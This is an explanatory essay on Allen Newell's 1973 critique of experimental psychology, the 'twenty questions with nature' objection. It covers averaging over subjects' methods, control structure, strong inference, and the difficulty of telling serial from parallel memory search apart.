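# Newell's "twenty questions with nature" objection and the search for mechanisms in complex systems

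## What did Newell object to?

The "twenty questions" objection is an argument about how the study of a complicated system makes progress, or fails to. Allen Newell, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, presented it to a room of experimental psychologists in May 1972. Their field was producing excellent experiments, but most answered a small question about the mind, often one with only two possible answers. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) compared this research to the parlour game twenty questions and doubted that the answers would add up to an account of how the mind works.

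Newell (1927–1992) trained in physics, tried a year of graduate mathematics at Princeton, and left for the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California. From 1955 he worked with Herbert Simon in Pittsburgh and the programmer Cliff Shaw on the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in symbolic logic. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Simon (1997) describes nearly everything Newell did afterwards as one project to understand human thought through computer simulation. Newell and Simon shared the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. So Newell criticised the psychologists as a theorist who built programs and who shared their view of the mind as a processor of information. Almost everything he heard that day supported that view.

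Published accounts muddle the dates of the meeting and its proceedings. The meeting was the eighth annual Carnegie Symposium on Cognition, held at Carnegie Mellon University on 19 May 1972. Academic Press published the proceedings, *Visual information processing*, in 1973, with Newell's comments as the sixth chapter.

### The symposium

William Chase, who edited the volume, had asked Newell to comment on all the papers. David Klahr spoke about how people judge the number of objects they see, Michael Posner about the codes the mind uses to hold what it sees and hears, and Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard about how long people take to rotate an image in their heads. Chase and Simon's paper was about how chess players see the board. Newell admired all of this work. He envied Cooper and Shepard their data and counted several of the speakers among his favourite experimenters.

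Newell had first planned to pick a speaker, write the year of that person's doctorate and the present year on the blackboard, calculate how many papers the speaker produced per year, and project that rate to retirement. He would then assume that the speaker wrote all those future papers, each as good as today's, and ask where psychology would be. He decided that this was too harsh to do to visitors, but he still described the exercise to them.

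Newell's worry came from his assignment as the theorist at the meeting. He tried to fit the papers together and could not, and he could not see how the speakers were doing it either. He followed their references back to earlier papers, many by the same people and just as good, and found that, with a few exceptions, later work had used only a tiny part of each. He expected the same to happen to the 1972 papers.

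### Phenomena and oppositions

Newell described the research style as having two levels. At the lower level, someone discovers a phenomenon, meaning a reproducible experimental effect, and a flurry of follow-up experiments establishes what makes it larger or smaller. At the higher level, psychologists try to explain the phenomenon by posing a binary opposition, a theoretical question with two possible answers, and running experiments to decide between them. Grand theories of the mind also existed, but Newell thought they were too remote from laboratory work to determine which experiment anyone ran next.

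To make the point, he printed two lists. The first had 59 phenomena, which he said he had written down in a few minutes, including only those he knew had been studied more than once. Some are familiar outside the laboratory, such as the moon looking larger near the horizon. In another, called subitizing, people can tell at a glance that there are three dots on a card but have to count a dozen.

The "continuous rotation effect" is second on the list. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings of angular objects, each made of ten cubes. Half of the pairs showed the same object from two angles, and the other half showed an object and its rotated mirror image. The time people took to recognise a match rose linearly with the angle between the views, from about one second at no rotation to between four and six seconds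 at 180 degrees. That is roughly 60 degrees a second, as though people were turning the object in their heads at a steady speed, which is what they reported doing.

Number 21 is the extra time people need to process a negated sentence. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* describes the version Herbert Clark and Chase used, in which a participant looks at a picture of a star above a cross and decides whether a sentence fits it. People take longer to judge "The cross is not above the star" than "The star is above the cross", though both are true.

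Newell's second list had 24 oppositions. Some are old and very broad, like nature versus nurture. Others belong to particular debates, such as whether people forget because memory traces decay or because other memories interfere, and whether learning is gradual or all at once. Two of them, serial versus parallel processing and exhaustive versus self-terminating search, are easiest to understand through the experiment that made them famous, which also supplied phenomenon number nine.

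Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed people between one and six digits, waited two seconds, and then showed a test digit. They pulled one lever if it had been in the series and another if it had not. Each extra digit in the series added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg concluded that people compared the test digit with the series one digit at a time, because the length of the series should hardly matter if they compared it with every digit at once, in the simplest kind of parallel search. He also calculated that the increase was too steep for a parallel search in which all the comparisons start together and the response waits for the slowest, provided the comparison times were independent of one another.

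That left the question of whether the search stops when it finds a match. If the test digit is absent from a series of *s* digits, the person must make *s* comparisons either way. If it is present, a self-terminating search, which stops at the match, needs (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average, or 3.5 instead of 6 for six digits. Response times for "yes" should then rise half as steeply with *s* as those for "no". Sternberg found nearly equal slopes and inferred that people scan the whole series even after they have found the digit.

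This is about as well as anyone can play the game, with two oppositions, a clear prediction from each side, and clean data. Yet *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009) later reported three kinds of search among its participants. Some people searched exhaustively, but only in a condition that involved recall. Others used a self-terminating search, and others responded in a way that fits a parallel search with limited resources. On these results, each of the rival models is right for some people under some conditions. Psychologists knew more in 2009 than in 1966, but they had not settled on one of the two alternatives in each original question.

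### Effect and mechanism

Newell's complaint rests on a distinction between establishing an effect, which means showing that something happens reliably and when, and knowing the mechanism that produces it. Knowing the mechanism means knowing which parts are involved, what each of them does, and how they produce the effect together. The philosopher Robert Cummins uses the tides as an example in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000). For centuries people predicted high water from tables without knowing why there were tides at all. Newton explained the tides by the moon's gravity, but his explanation did not improve the predictions, which still come from tables.

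Naming an effect does not explain it. Molière made fun of doctors who explained that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". A psychologist who attributes slow responses to negative sentences to "the negation effect" makes the same mistake, since the slow responses are the effect. Their cause is still disputed half a century after Newell's list. One account is that people first represent the situation that the sentence denies, and only then the actual one. Researchers who reject this account think people can represent the actual situation directly, and *"Looking at" Negation* (2021) reports their suggestion that the delay may come from the artificial settings of the experiments. Some evidence supports this. "The train wasn't late" is easy to understand when the train is usually late, and *Contrary to Expectations* (2021) notes that a suitable context shrinks the delay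 and sometimes removes it. But other studies still find a delay in supportive contexts.

Newell pointed to the same gap in his remarks to individual speakers. He told Cooper and Shepard that their data impressed him extraordinarily, but that he thought it unlikely that anything in the head was rotating continuously. Much of what was known about the visual system suggested that it takes samples in space and time, and it would be odd for a system that samples at early stages to become continuous at later ones. The straight line on their graph could be sound even if the obvious explanation, continuous rotation, was false. He told Chase and Simon that they had clearly established a phenomenon that goes with chess skill, and a theory of how it could arise, but had not yet explained why masters play better chess. To explain that, somebody would have to build a program based on their theory and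 see how it played.

Effects can still be evidence of how a system works. Cummins imagines two calculating machines that both multiply correctly, one by the long multiplication taught in school and the other by adding the number to itself repeatedly. Their answers are identical, but only the second machine takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. Nobody would build a theory just to explain that difference in timing, but it is a good clue to what is going on inside each machine, and reaction times give psychologists the same sort of clue about people. Nearly thirty years after the symposium, Cummins thought the trouble was that psychology had far more effects to explain than ideas to explain them with.

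### The claim

In the parlour game of twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the others have twenty yes-or-no questions to identify it. A well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty are enough to pick out one thing from about a million (2^20). Newell thought that many psychologists, usually without spelling it out, regarded research in this way. The researcher asks a general question, preferably with two possible answers, settles it by experiment, gains one bit of information, and goes on to the next. Each experiment risks little and gives feedback from nature, so the policy looks unbeatable. Newell objected that the questions never really seemed to get answered. Issues grew less clear with time, and psychologists tired of them or drifted off to others.

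Newell took an example from an issue of *Science* that arrived while he was preparing his comments. When people hear three items in the left ear and, simultaneously, three in the right, they find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them in pairs. In the 1950s, Donald Broadbent had explained this by the time it takes to switch between two channels. Newell estimated that some hundreds of papers followed. In the new issue, Arthur Wingfield and his co-author Byrnes proposed that memories fade with time, and that the two ways of reporting require items to be held in memory for different lengths of time. Newell declined to judge whether they were right, but he was confident that they had not settled the matter.

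This is thin evidence for a verdict on a whole discipline. It is a single case, which he said he came across by accident, and he did not tally how the 24 oppositions on his list had turned out. His argument rested mostly on his long familiarity with the literature.

Newell's objection is narrower than his title suggests. He asked his audience to suppose that psychology went on as it was for thirty years and produced another hundred or so phenomena and another forty oppositions. He could not convince himself that the results would add up, "even if one had another 300 papers of similar, excellent ilk". But he thought each paper at the symposium made a contribution, and he insisted that psychology should depend no less than before on experimental fact. He approved of the phenomena on his list and hoped their number would double in ten years. He also exempted from the objection a few lines of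 work that already gave quantitative explanations for a whole class of phenomena.

Later summaries sometimes make Newell sound more radical than he was. John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, who worked with him on his last big project, wrote in AI Magazine's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) that Newell proposed in his 1973 paper that psychologists already had enough data to determine much of the mind's structure. Newell did come to think so later, and Simon reports the view in connection with a 1990 book. But Newell didn't argue this in the 1973 paper, where he wanted more phenomena.

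Newell wanted psychology's results to add up to a science adequate to the complexity of human beings, one that would encompass their behaviour. This standard was demanding but vague, and he proposed no way of measuring how close psychology had come to it. He was more concrete about artificial intelligence, where he felt that work did accumulate because people kept writing programs that did everything earlier programs had done and more. He felt that the experimental literature lacked anything comparable, since a new paper could take one result from an old one and ignore the rest.

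Newell presented this criticism tentatively. He admitted to drawing a caricature to get the audience's attention, though one with some merit. He opened by calling himself "a man who is half and half". He was distressed and confused, but also quite content and delighted at how far psychology had come in a decade. He spent most of the talk on what distressed him. His diagnosis concerned the many ways a person can perform the same task, and he made three suggestions for working differently.

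Newell ended on his more contented view, concluding that perhaps everyone should simply go on playing twenty questions, and that by 1992 they would have homed in on the essential structure of the mind. This gave the game twenty years instead of thirty. He chose 1992 as a retirement date that "might as well be my own", since he would turn 65 that March. He died of cancer on 19 July 1992, while still working on Soar, a computer model he hoped would show what a single theory of the whole mind might look like.

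## Why did Newell think the answers would not add up?

Newell thought the answers would not add up for two reasons. Experimenters often did not know how their subjects were doing the task, and the results of one experiment did little to constrain how anyone interpreted the next. He attributed the first problem to a gap in psychological theory, which described the mind's basic operations but not what controls their order.

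### The subject's method

Newell held that the most fundamental fact about behaviour is that it is programmable, meaning that people shape what they do to suit their own ends. To predict what someone will do in an experiment, a psychologist needs to know the person's goal, the structure of the task, and the person's fixed mental limits, such as how much they can hold in mind at once. These leave only a small number of methods the person could be using, and the psychologist can predict the behaviour from the method.

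A child adding 3 and 6 might remember the answer, count from one up to nine, or start at six and count on three more. All three methods give the same answer, but they take different numbers of steps, so each should produce a different pattern of response times. An experimenter who knows only the problem and the answer cannot tell which pattern to expect.

Newell turned this point into two rules he called injunctions. The first is "Know the method your subject is using to perform the experimental task." The speakers at the symposium were already working hard on this. For example, when David Klahr's subjects counted dots, on the largest displays they answered a little faster than the trend predicted. Klahr's explanation was that they knew there were never more than five dots and could stop early.

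The second injunction is "Never average over methods." An experimenter who does so gets "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity". Spurious regularity is worse because it is harder to recognize as an error, so it can survive for years.

One such regularity lasted about fifteen years in research on children's arithmetic. Psychologists widely believed that first and second graders add by counting on from the larger number. If so, the time a child takes should increase linearly with the smaller number, and it did, in Europe and North America, and for individual children as well as groups. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, reported the same linear increase when he averaged over all trials. But he had also asked the children how they got their answers. They described five approaches, and most children used at least three. They reported counting on from the larger number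 in only 36% of trials. The counting-on model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times in those trials, but never as much as 40% in the others.

So the finding replicated, but the explanation was wrong for most of the trials. More experiments of the same kind would have made psychologists more confident in that explanation.

People sometimes misreport the method they used. In a later experiment, some of the four- and five-year-olds Siegler tested said they had counted from one even though they had audibly started at the larger number. The reports in the earlier work are credible mainly because the response times matched them.

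### Averages that describe no one

Newell's classic example of averaging over methods was the learning curve. Suppose people are learning which of two buttons goes with a picture. Each person guesses, and is right half the time, until they learn the answer. From then on they are always right. After each trial, a person who is still guessing has a 0.3 chance of learning the answer.

On the first trial everyone guesses, so average accuracy is 0.50. By the second trial 30% have learned and 70% are still guessing, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. By the third trial 49% are still guessing and accuracy is 0.755, and by the fourth it is 0.829. In general, average accuracy on trial *n* is

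1 − 0.5 × 0.7^(*n* − 1).

This is a smooth curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. It looks like gradual learning, but each learner jumps from 50% to 100% accuracy and is never 65% or 75.5% accurate.

The formula also describes a group of people who really learn gradually, each of whom becomes 30% less likely to make an error with every trial. The averages are identical, so an experimenter could not distinguish the two groups with any amount of averaged data, but could do so by looking at individual records of the trials before each person's last error. People who learn all at once are still guessing on those trials, so they are right half the time however late the trial comes, while people who learn gradually get better.

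Psychologists knew about this danger long before 1973. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, trace the warnings to Krechevsky in the 1930s and Estes in the 1950s, and argue that neuroscientists still fall into the trap. Researchers average over animals that learn at different times and over all the trials in a session, which can hide a sudden improvement partway through the session. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies the warning to people learning to sort things by a rule. Each person may discover the rule suddenly but at a different moment, so the average for any block of trials mixes people who have found the rule with people who haven't. The paper also criticizes some of its authors' own earlier work on these grounds.

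Averaging can also distort learning that really is gradual. If each person improves along an exponential curve, their relative rate of improvement stays constant. But *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes simulations in which averages of such curves looked like power functions, whose relative rate of improvement slows with practice. A theorist who assumed that the average described individuals would then try to explain a slowdown that none of them showed.

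Some smooth learning curves are real. In 2004 Gallistel and colleagues argued that individual animals usually start responding abruptly, and that averaging produces the gradual curve. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tested this on rats that heard a sound or saw a light for 30 seconds before a food pellet arrived. He counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray over 360 trials. The average curve was almost perfectly exponential, but averaging could have produced that shape, so he fitted a separate curve to each of 22 rats, allowing for either a sudden step or a slow climb. Most rats started responding within the first two days, but then improved rather slowly. One that he called typical took 75 trials to get from 10% to 90% of its final level.

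Moore and Kuchibhotla describe an experiment in which mice learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on occasional trials without water than on ordinary trials. Moore and Kuchibhotla infer that the mice learned the rule quickly but took much longer to act on it reliably when water was available. If that is right, "continuous versus all-or-none learning", the third opposition on Newell's list, is a poor question to ask about these mice, because the answer depends on whether "learning" refers to what they know or what they do.

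Averages are still useful, since a researcher who wants to know whether damage to some brain region impairs learning has to compare groups. But it is a mistake to assume that the process inside each individual has the same shape as the average.

Newell found two near misses at the symposium, where the speakers had presented their data both pooled and separated. At one stage of Klahr's analysis, people took 66 milliseconds longer for each extra dot when there were few enough to take in at a glance. When Klahr removed the trials with eye movements and looked at a single subject, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. He made both changes at once, so the eye movements may not account for the whole drop. The new figure changes how the result compares with Sternberg's, whose subjects took 38 milliseconds to compare each digit in memory. Taking in a dot looks slower than that on the first figure and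 faster on the second. Newell was grateful for the separation, but asked whether anyone could assume that it had gone far enough.

The other near miss was in Cooper and Shepard's data on mental rotation. One of their graphs showed response times rising along a curve as the angle increased, and another a straight line. The line was straight because it averaged over different starting positions. Newell remarked that if Cooper and Shepard had obtained the straight line first and stopped there, the problem of interpreting the curve would never have arisen. Strictly speaking, they averaged over conditions, not methods.

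Later work on the curve did bring in methods. In these experiments, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. Hock and Tromley (1978), in *Mental rotation and perceptual uprightness*, pointed out that some letters still look upright when tilted a long way. Those letters produced the curve, while letters that soon stop looking upright produced a straight line. Kung and Hamm (2010), in *A model of rotated mirror/normal letter discriminations*, proposed that people mentally rotate the letter on only some trials, and that the share of those trials grows in proportion to the tilt.

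Suppose people always rotate an upside-down letter, but rotate a letter lying on its side only half the time. A quarter turn takes half as long as a half turn, so on average the sideways letter adds only a quarter as much time as the upside-down one. Average response time plotted against angle would then curve, even though people rotate the letters at a steady speed. In *Individual differences in the mixture ratio of rotation and nonrotation trials*, Searle and Hamm (2012) added that the proportion of trials that involve rotation may differ from person to person.

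### The missing control structure

To know someone's method, we need to know what determines the order of their mental operations, as well as which operations they can perform. Newell explained this with Fortran, a programming language that scientists used for calculations. Fortran has primitive operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or storing a value. It also has a control structure, which determines which operation runs next and under what condition. This structure includes the order of the statements, loops that repeat a step and branches that depend on a result. Someone who knew only the operations could not work out which programs are possible, or which could finish in a given time.

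Sternberg's memory experiment can illustrate what goes wrong without a control structure. Suppose the mind has two operations, comparing the test digit with a digit in memory and checking whether any comparison has found a match. A self-terminating search checks after every comparison, while an exhaustive search makes all its comparisons and checks once at the end. Let each comparison take 38 milliseconds, and let the test digit be one of six in memory. If a check takes 10 milliseconds, the self-terminating search takes 168 milliseconds on average and the exhaustive search takes 238. If a check takes 100 milliseconds, the self-terminating search takes 483 and the exhaustive search takes 328. The exhaustive search is faster when checking is slow because it checks only once. A theorist who is free to choose both the order of the operations and how long each takes can make either search look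 sensible.

Newell's main example was the memory model that Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published in 1968. It had three stores: a sensory register that holds what has just reached the senses, a short-term store and a long-term store. The stores were fixed, but how people used them depended on "control processes", such as silently repeating a phone number to keep it in mind. Newell considered the work justly influential and granted that it fitted a number of tasks with quantitative precision. But it had no theory of how control processes work. Atkinson and Shiffrin devised a separate model for each task, and Newell complained that they used control as a deus ex machina.

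In *Atkinson and Shiffrin's (1968) influential model overshadowed their contemporary theory*, Wixted (2023) points out that Atkinson and Shiffrin offered a general framework for building specific models, and that textbooks later mistook the simplest version for the whole theory. Some textbooks reported that later research had refuted the theory, for instance by finding a separate short-term store for images. Wixted shows that the 1968 chapter already allowed for such a store, and counts this in its favour. By Newell's argument, however, this flexibility may be a weakness. If a framework can accept one short-term store or several, and any control process that a task seems to need, experiments can refute the models built within it but will have trouble refuting the framework itself.

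Psychologists also face a circular problem. Newell wanted them to discover the fixed structure of the mind first and then use it to infer people's methods. But they can only study that structure by giving people tasks, which people do by some method. Atkinson and Shiffrin ran into this problem. They estimated that words fade from the short-term store within about 15 to 30 seconds, but warned that the rate was hard to measure because people rehearse. The measured time may therefore reflect rehearsal instead of fading.

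Newell proposed modeling memory, basic operations and control together. Such a model makes definite predictions about how long each method takes and how much memory it uses, which experiments can test. He compared the job to working out a computer's machine language from the output of its programs, without seeing any code. He admitted that this would be hard, because there is an immense number of possible control structures and almost any method can run on each of them. A single task would therefore not identify the right one. In 1973 Newell could still only hope that a large and varied set of tasks would, because each control structure would leave its own pattern of processing times and memory loads.

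### Loose linkage

A psychologist who knew the method in every experiment would still have to put the results together. Newell thought the field was bad at this, and he chose Michael Posner's paper as his example because Posner did it unusually well. Posner related sets of experiments to one another, but he worked with qualitative summaries and could pick the ones that bore on his present concern.

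Binary oppositions encourage researchers to neglect the details of experiments. If an experiment is meant to decide between one memory store and two, later papers will cite its conclusion and leave out the timing, the materials, the instructions and the exact size of the effect. Other researchers then cannot tell whether two studies are comparable, a property that later critics call commensurability, or whether they contradict each other in some less obvious way. The details remain in the original papers, where any reviewer can find them and reopen the argument.

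The dispute over dichotic listening is an example. People who hear three items in each ear find it easier to report them ear by ear than in pairs. Broadbent attributed the difference to switching between ears, since reporting in pairs requires five switches and reporting ear by ear requires only one. Eighteen years later, Wingfield and Byrnes explained it without switching. They calculated how long each item had to wait in memory before the listener reported it. A single forgetting curve, on which recall depended only on the waiting time, accounted for both ways of reporting, because the grouping changed how long the items waited.

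Suppose that the pairs arrive a second apart and that the listener starts reporting a second after the last pair, at one item per second. In an ear-by-ear report, the items from the first ear wait three seconds each and the items from the second ear wait six. In a report by pairs, the waits are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 seconds. The average is 4.5 seconds either way. On these assumptions, fading memories explain the difference only if people forget fast at first and more slowly later, so that the benefit of three short waits outweighs the harm of three long ones. Otherwise, the explanation requires that people report pairs at a slower pace. The verdict "decay, not switching" leaves out these conditions, which a reader needs to judge it.

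Newell objected to a field that let Wingfield and Byrnes challenge a large body of work with a single result, without accounting for the rest of it. He proposed that nobody should challenge one part of a pattern of results without showing that the challenge also fits, or overturns, a substantial part of the whole. He knew it would sound strange to call a paper like theirs "theoretically irresponsible".

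This standard would protect bad theories if it were applied to every new finding, because anyone with one sound anomaly would have to reinterpret hundreds of papers before anybody listened. It is more reasonable as a standard for explanations. Wingfield and Byrnes were entitled to report their curve without meeting it, but the claim that fading rather than switching causes the difference needed wider support.

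The role of fading was still an open question decades later. Berman, Jonides and Lewis (2009) used a new procedure designed to keep rehearsal from confusing the results. They found that the passage of time alone had very small effects on short-term memory and that interference from other material did much more damage. This would count against an explanation that relies on substantial forgetting within a few seconds, but only if someone showed that the tasks in the two studies draw on memory in the same way. Berman and colleagues tested whether people recognised items, while Wingfield and Byrnes asked them to recall what they had heard in two ears at once.

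### What is special about people

Newell expected his audience to protest that every science works like this. He replied that other sciences may not have had "such a slippery eel to contend with". He thought the normal means of science might not be enough because the same person can use radically different methods for the same basic task, depending on their goal, what they already know, and small details of the task and its rewards.

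This reply fits some of his reasons much better than others. People have purposes, and they form ideas about the experiment they are in. Klahr's subjects exploited the five-dot limit to save time without being told to. People also learn from being tested. Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins gave young children problems like 2 + 23, which are tedious to solve by counting from one. Within two sessions, counting on from the larger number rose from 15% to 65% of the trials in which the children counted, and they kept using it after the problems became easier. The experiment had changed the methods it was meant to study, and experimenters cannot undo that kind of change.

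The psychologists of 1973 also could not see the program running, which made it much harder to identify a method. This limit on access would not apply to every system that can do a task in several ways.

Other parts of the diagnosis do not depend on having a human subject. Cummins describes two kinds of calculating machine, one that does long multiplication and one that does repeated addition. Neither has purposes, but averaging the calculation times of a mixed batch of these machines would still produce a curve that describes neither kind. The same problem would arise with a single system that has two ways of reaching the same answer, and a trained neural network may be such a system. The argument about control structure is just as general, because if a machine's parts can operate in different orders, a list of the parts does not specify how it does any particular task.

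Loose linkage depends even less on the subjects being human, because it comes from how researchers summarise and use one another's results. If they passed on only verdicts, they would have the same trouble studying a machine whose every part they could inspect.

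## When does testing one hypothesis after another work?

The strategy Newell doubted already had a well-known defence in *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964). John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, argued that some sciences advance much faster than others, perhaps ten times as fast, mainly because their researchers reason differently. He thought molecular biologists and particle physicists owed much of their success to a routine anyone could learn. They think of several hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them, and run it carefully enough to get a clean result. Then they repeat these steps with the remaining hypotheses.

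Platt compared this to climbing a tree and letting the result at each fork decide which branch to take. Chemistry students work this way when they identify an unknown sample. They add a reagent, and if a red precipitate forms, they know which group the sample belongs to and which reagent to add next. If none forms, they add a different reagent next.

His main examples came from research on DNA. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that the molecule has two strands wound around each other, and biologists wanted to know whether the strands separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen, and sorted their DNA by density in a centrifuge. If the old strands stayed together, the next generation should have had some heavy DNA and some light. Meselson and Stahl found only DNA of intermediate density.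 Either each molecule had one old strand and one new one, or old and new pieces were scattered through both strands. After another generation, half the DNA was intermediate and half was light. Scattering would have produced a single density between those two, so only the first hypothesis survived.

Even in molecular biology, the answer to an either/or question was sometimes "both". Alexander Rich investigated whether DNA always has two strands or can have three, and found that it can have either, depending on the concentration of ions around it. This answer was still useful because one measurable variable explained the difference.

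Platt also reported a 1958 speech to biologists by the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard told them that if they stopped experimenting for a while and thought about how a cell could make proteins, they would find about five ways, not fifty, and a few experiments would be enough to tell them apart.

Platt makes a good case that the method can work, but he chose his examples from sciences that were doing well. He admitted that every field can point to a few decisive experiments, and argued that molecular biologists were unusual in reasoning this way every day. He did not look for fields where researchers had used the method and got stuck. Sternberg's 1966 memory experiment is a good candidate for such a case, since psychologists were still arguing about its result decades later.

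### What twenty answers are worth

Newell described a settled question as a "bits-worth" of progress. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can separate 2^20, or 1,048,576, possibilities. The 24 oppositions on Newell's list would distinguish 16,777,216 kinds of mind if they were independent, so in principle psychologists were asking plenty of questions.

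The arithmetic assumes that the players know the full list of possibilities, that each question divides the remaining ones about equally, that every answer is correct, and that the answer to one question does not depend on the answers to others. Experiments can violate all four assumptions.

If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. One mistake is enough to ruin the search, because it sends the player down the wrong branch, where every later question is about the wrong possibilities.

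Information theory gives the minimum price of such errors. An answer that is wrong with probability *p* carries

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which is 0.53 when *p* is 0.1. Twenty bits therefore require at least 38 answers, even if the player chooses the questions as cleverly as possible. Simple repetition costs more. A player who asks each question three times and takes the majority answer uses 60 questions and gets all twenty right 57% of the time. Asking five times each takes 100 questions and raises this to 84%.

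So random error slows research but doesn't make it hopeless. But repeating a test helps only if the errors are independent. The mistaken account of how children add passed the same test on two continents because researchers on both were averaging over the same mixture of the children's methods.

Badly chosen questions also make the search longer. "Is it a violin?" is a poor way to begin the game, since the answer will almost certainly be no. A question with a 1% chance of a yes yields 0.08 bits on average, so it takes about twelve such questions to gain one bit. Researchers do something similar when they test one favourite theory against the vague alternative that it is false. Platt recommended working with several hypotheses at once, as the geologist T. C. Chamberlin had urged in the 1890s. Chamberlin's reason was that scientists with only one hypothesis become fond of it. The low information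 yield of unlikely guesses is another reason.

Testing one hypothesis after another fails most badly when the list of hypotheses is incomplete. If the true hypothesis is missing, a researcher can eliminate all but one of the wrong ones and then believe the one that remains. Szilard could count the possible ways to make a protein because chemistry allowed so few, but nobody in 1973 could do the same for the ways a person might remember six digits.

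### When the answers depend on each other

The parlour game also depends on an answer staying true when the questions change. But in an experiment, the effect of one factor may depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction.

Imagine two laboratories that study whether students do better on a test after reading a worked example. One laboratory recruits beginners and the other recruits trained students. These are the average scores, invented for the purpose:

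| | Beginners | Trained students |
|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 50 | 80 |
| Worked example | 60 | 70 |

The first laboratory finds that the example raises scores by 10 points, and the second finds that it lowers them by 10. A third, which recruits equal numbers of both kinds of student, gets an average of 65 with or without the example and reports no effect. All three do careful work and describe their own students correctly, but their results contradict one another as answers to the question "do worked examples help?"

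If *A* is 1 for students who read the example and *B* is 1 for students with training, a single equation reproduces the whole table:

score = 50 + 10*A* + 30*B* − 20*AB*.

Testing one factor at a time cannot reveal the last term. Starting from beginners with no example, a researcher will measure a gain of 10 from adding only the example and a gain of 30 from adding only training. But trained students who read the example score 70, not the 90 they would score if the two gains added up.

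When only two factors might interact, a researcher can easily test all four combinations. Each added factor doubles the number of combinations, so twenty factors have 1,048,576. The same doubling helps a player of twenty questions, who can distinguish twice as many possibilities with each added question. Testing one factor at a time is safe when interactions are weak, or when a researcher can remove the other factors, as biochemists do when they study a reaction in a test tube.

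### Two theories with the same response times

A question can also go unanswered because both answers predict the same data. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) describes how this happened with a question Sternberg thought he had answered: whether people compare a test digit with the digits in memory one at a time or all at once.

The simplest case has two digits, *a* and *b*. Suppose a person compares both at once, and each comparison takes a random time with an exponential distribution, so its chance of finishing in the next millisecond stays the same however long it has been running. If the comparisons for *a* and *b* finish at rates *u* and *v*, the time until one of them finishes is exponential with rate *u* + *v*, and *a* finishes first with probability *u*/(*u* + *v*). If *a* finishes first, the remaining time for *b* is exponential with rate *v*, as though *b* had just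 started.

A serial model can match the parallel one. It begins with *a* with probability *u*/(*u* + *v*), and otherwise with *b*. It processes the first digit at rate *u* + *v*, then the other at that digit's original rate (*u* for *a*, *v* for *b*). The order and times at which the digits finish have exactly the same probabilities as in the parallel model, so no amount of data on finishing times can distinguish the two.

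A parallel model can also produce the results expected of a serial one, and it looks quite natural, whereas some people may find this serial model contrived because its speed changes halfway through. Sternberg found that response times rose by 38 milliseconds per digit. Suppose people compare all the digits at once but divide a fixed amount of mental capacity among them. With six digits, each gets a sixth of the capacity and would take 228 milliseconds on average if its share stayed the same. The first of the six finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. If the other five then divide its share among themselves, the next finishes after another 38 milliseconds, and so on until the last. The total time therefore rises in a straight line, by 38 milliseconds per digit.

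Sternberg had ruled out only parallel models in which extra digits do not slow each comparison. In the exponential version of such a model, if each comparison takes 100 milliseconds on average, the slowest of two takes 150 on average, the slowest of three 183, and the slowest of six 245. This curve flattens as digits are added, unlike his data. His list did not include parallel models with limited capacity, in which extra digits slow each comparison.

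Townsend concluded that a rising straight line mainly shows that capacity is limited. A flat line is better evidence because it counts against ordinary serial search. He complained that many psychologists still treated a rising line as proof of serial search, although the field had known about the mimicry since the early 1970s. Some said the serial explanation was simpler. Townsend replied that simplicity is hard to measure, and that "as if serial" tends to become "serial" when people repeat it often.

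Physicists run into this problem too. Platt observed that Bohr's early theory of the atom and Schrödinger's later one predict exactly the same value for the Rydberg constant, which governs the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Physicists had to compare the theories on other predictions. Psychologists who wanted to distinguish serial from parallel search had to do the same, and it took them some time to find predictions that differed.

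### Did the question ever close?

Several of the tests Townsend recommended do distinguish serial from parallel search. In one, people look for a target in displays that consist entirely of targets or entirely of other items. When every item is a target, a serial searcher can stop after the first, so the number of items doesn't affect the search time. A parallel searcher is likely to finish sooner when there are more targets, because more comparisons run at once and only one has to finish. Results from this design mostly favoured parallel search.

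Sternberg's later work led to a more general method. The experimenter keeps the number of items at two and makes each one harder separately. Suppose an easy comparison takes 100 milliseconds and a hard one takes 140, and the person must finish both before answering. In a serial search, the total is 200 milliseconds with two easy items, 240 with one hard item and 280 with two, so each hard item adds 40 milliseconds. In a parallel search, the person waits only for the slower comparison, so the totals are 100, 140 and 140, and the second hard item adds no time. Real comparison times vary, which makes the difference between the two kinds of search smaller but doesn't reverse it.

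Psychologists took nearly forty years to try this on Sternberg's task. In an experiment in Belgrade, five people memorised two nonsense syllables and then judged whether a third matched either of them. The experimenters made a comparison harder by choosing a memorised syllable that sounded like the test syllable, and they waited either 0.7 or 2 seconds before the test. One person's responses fitted serial search at both delays, and another's fitted parallel search at both. The other three seemed to search serially after the short delay and in parallel after the long one. If the experimenters had averaged everyone's results, the slowdowns from harder comparisons would have added up, and they would have concluded that people search serially.

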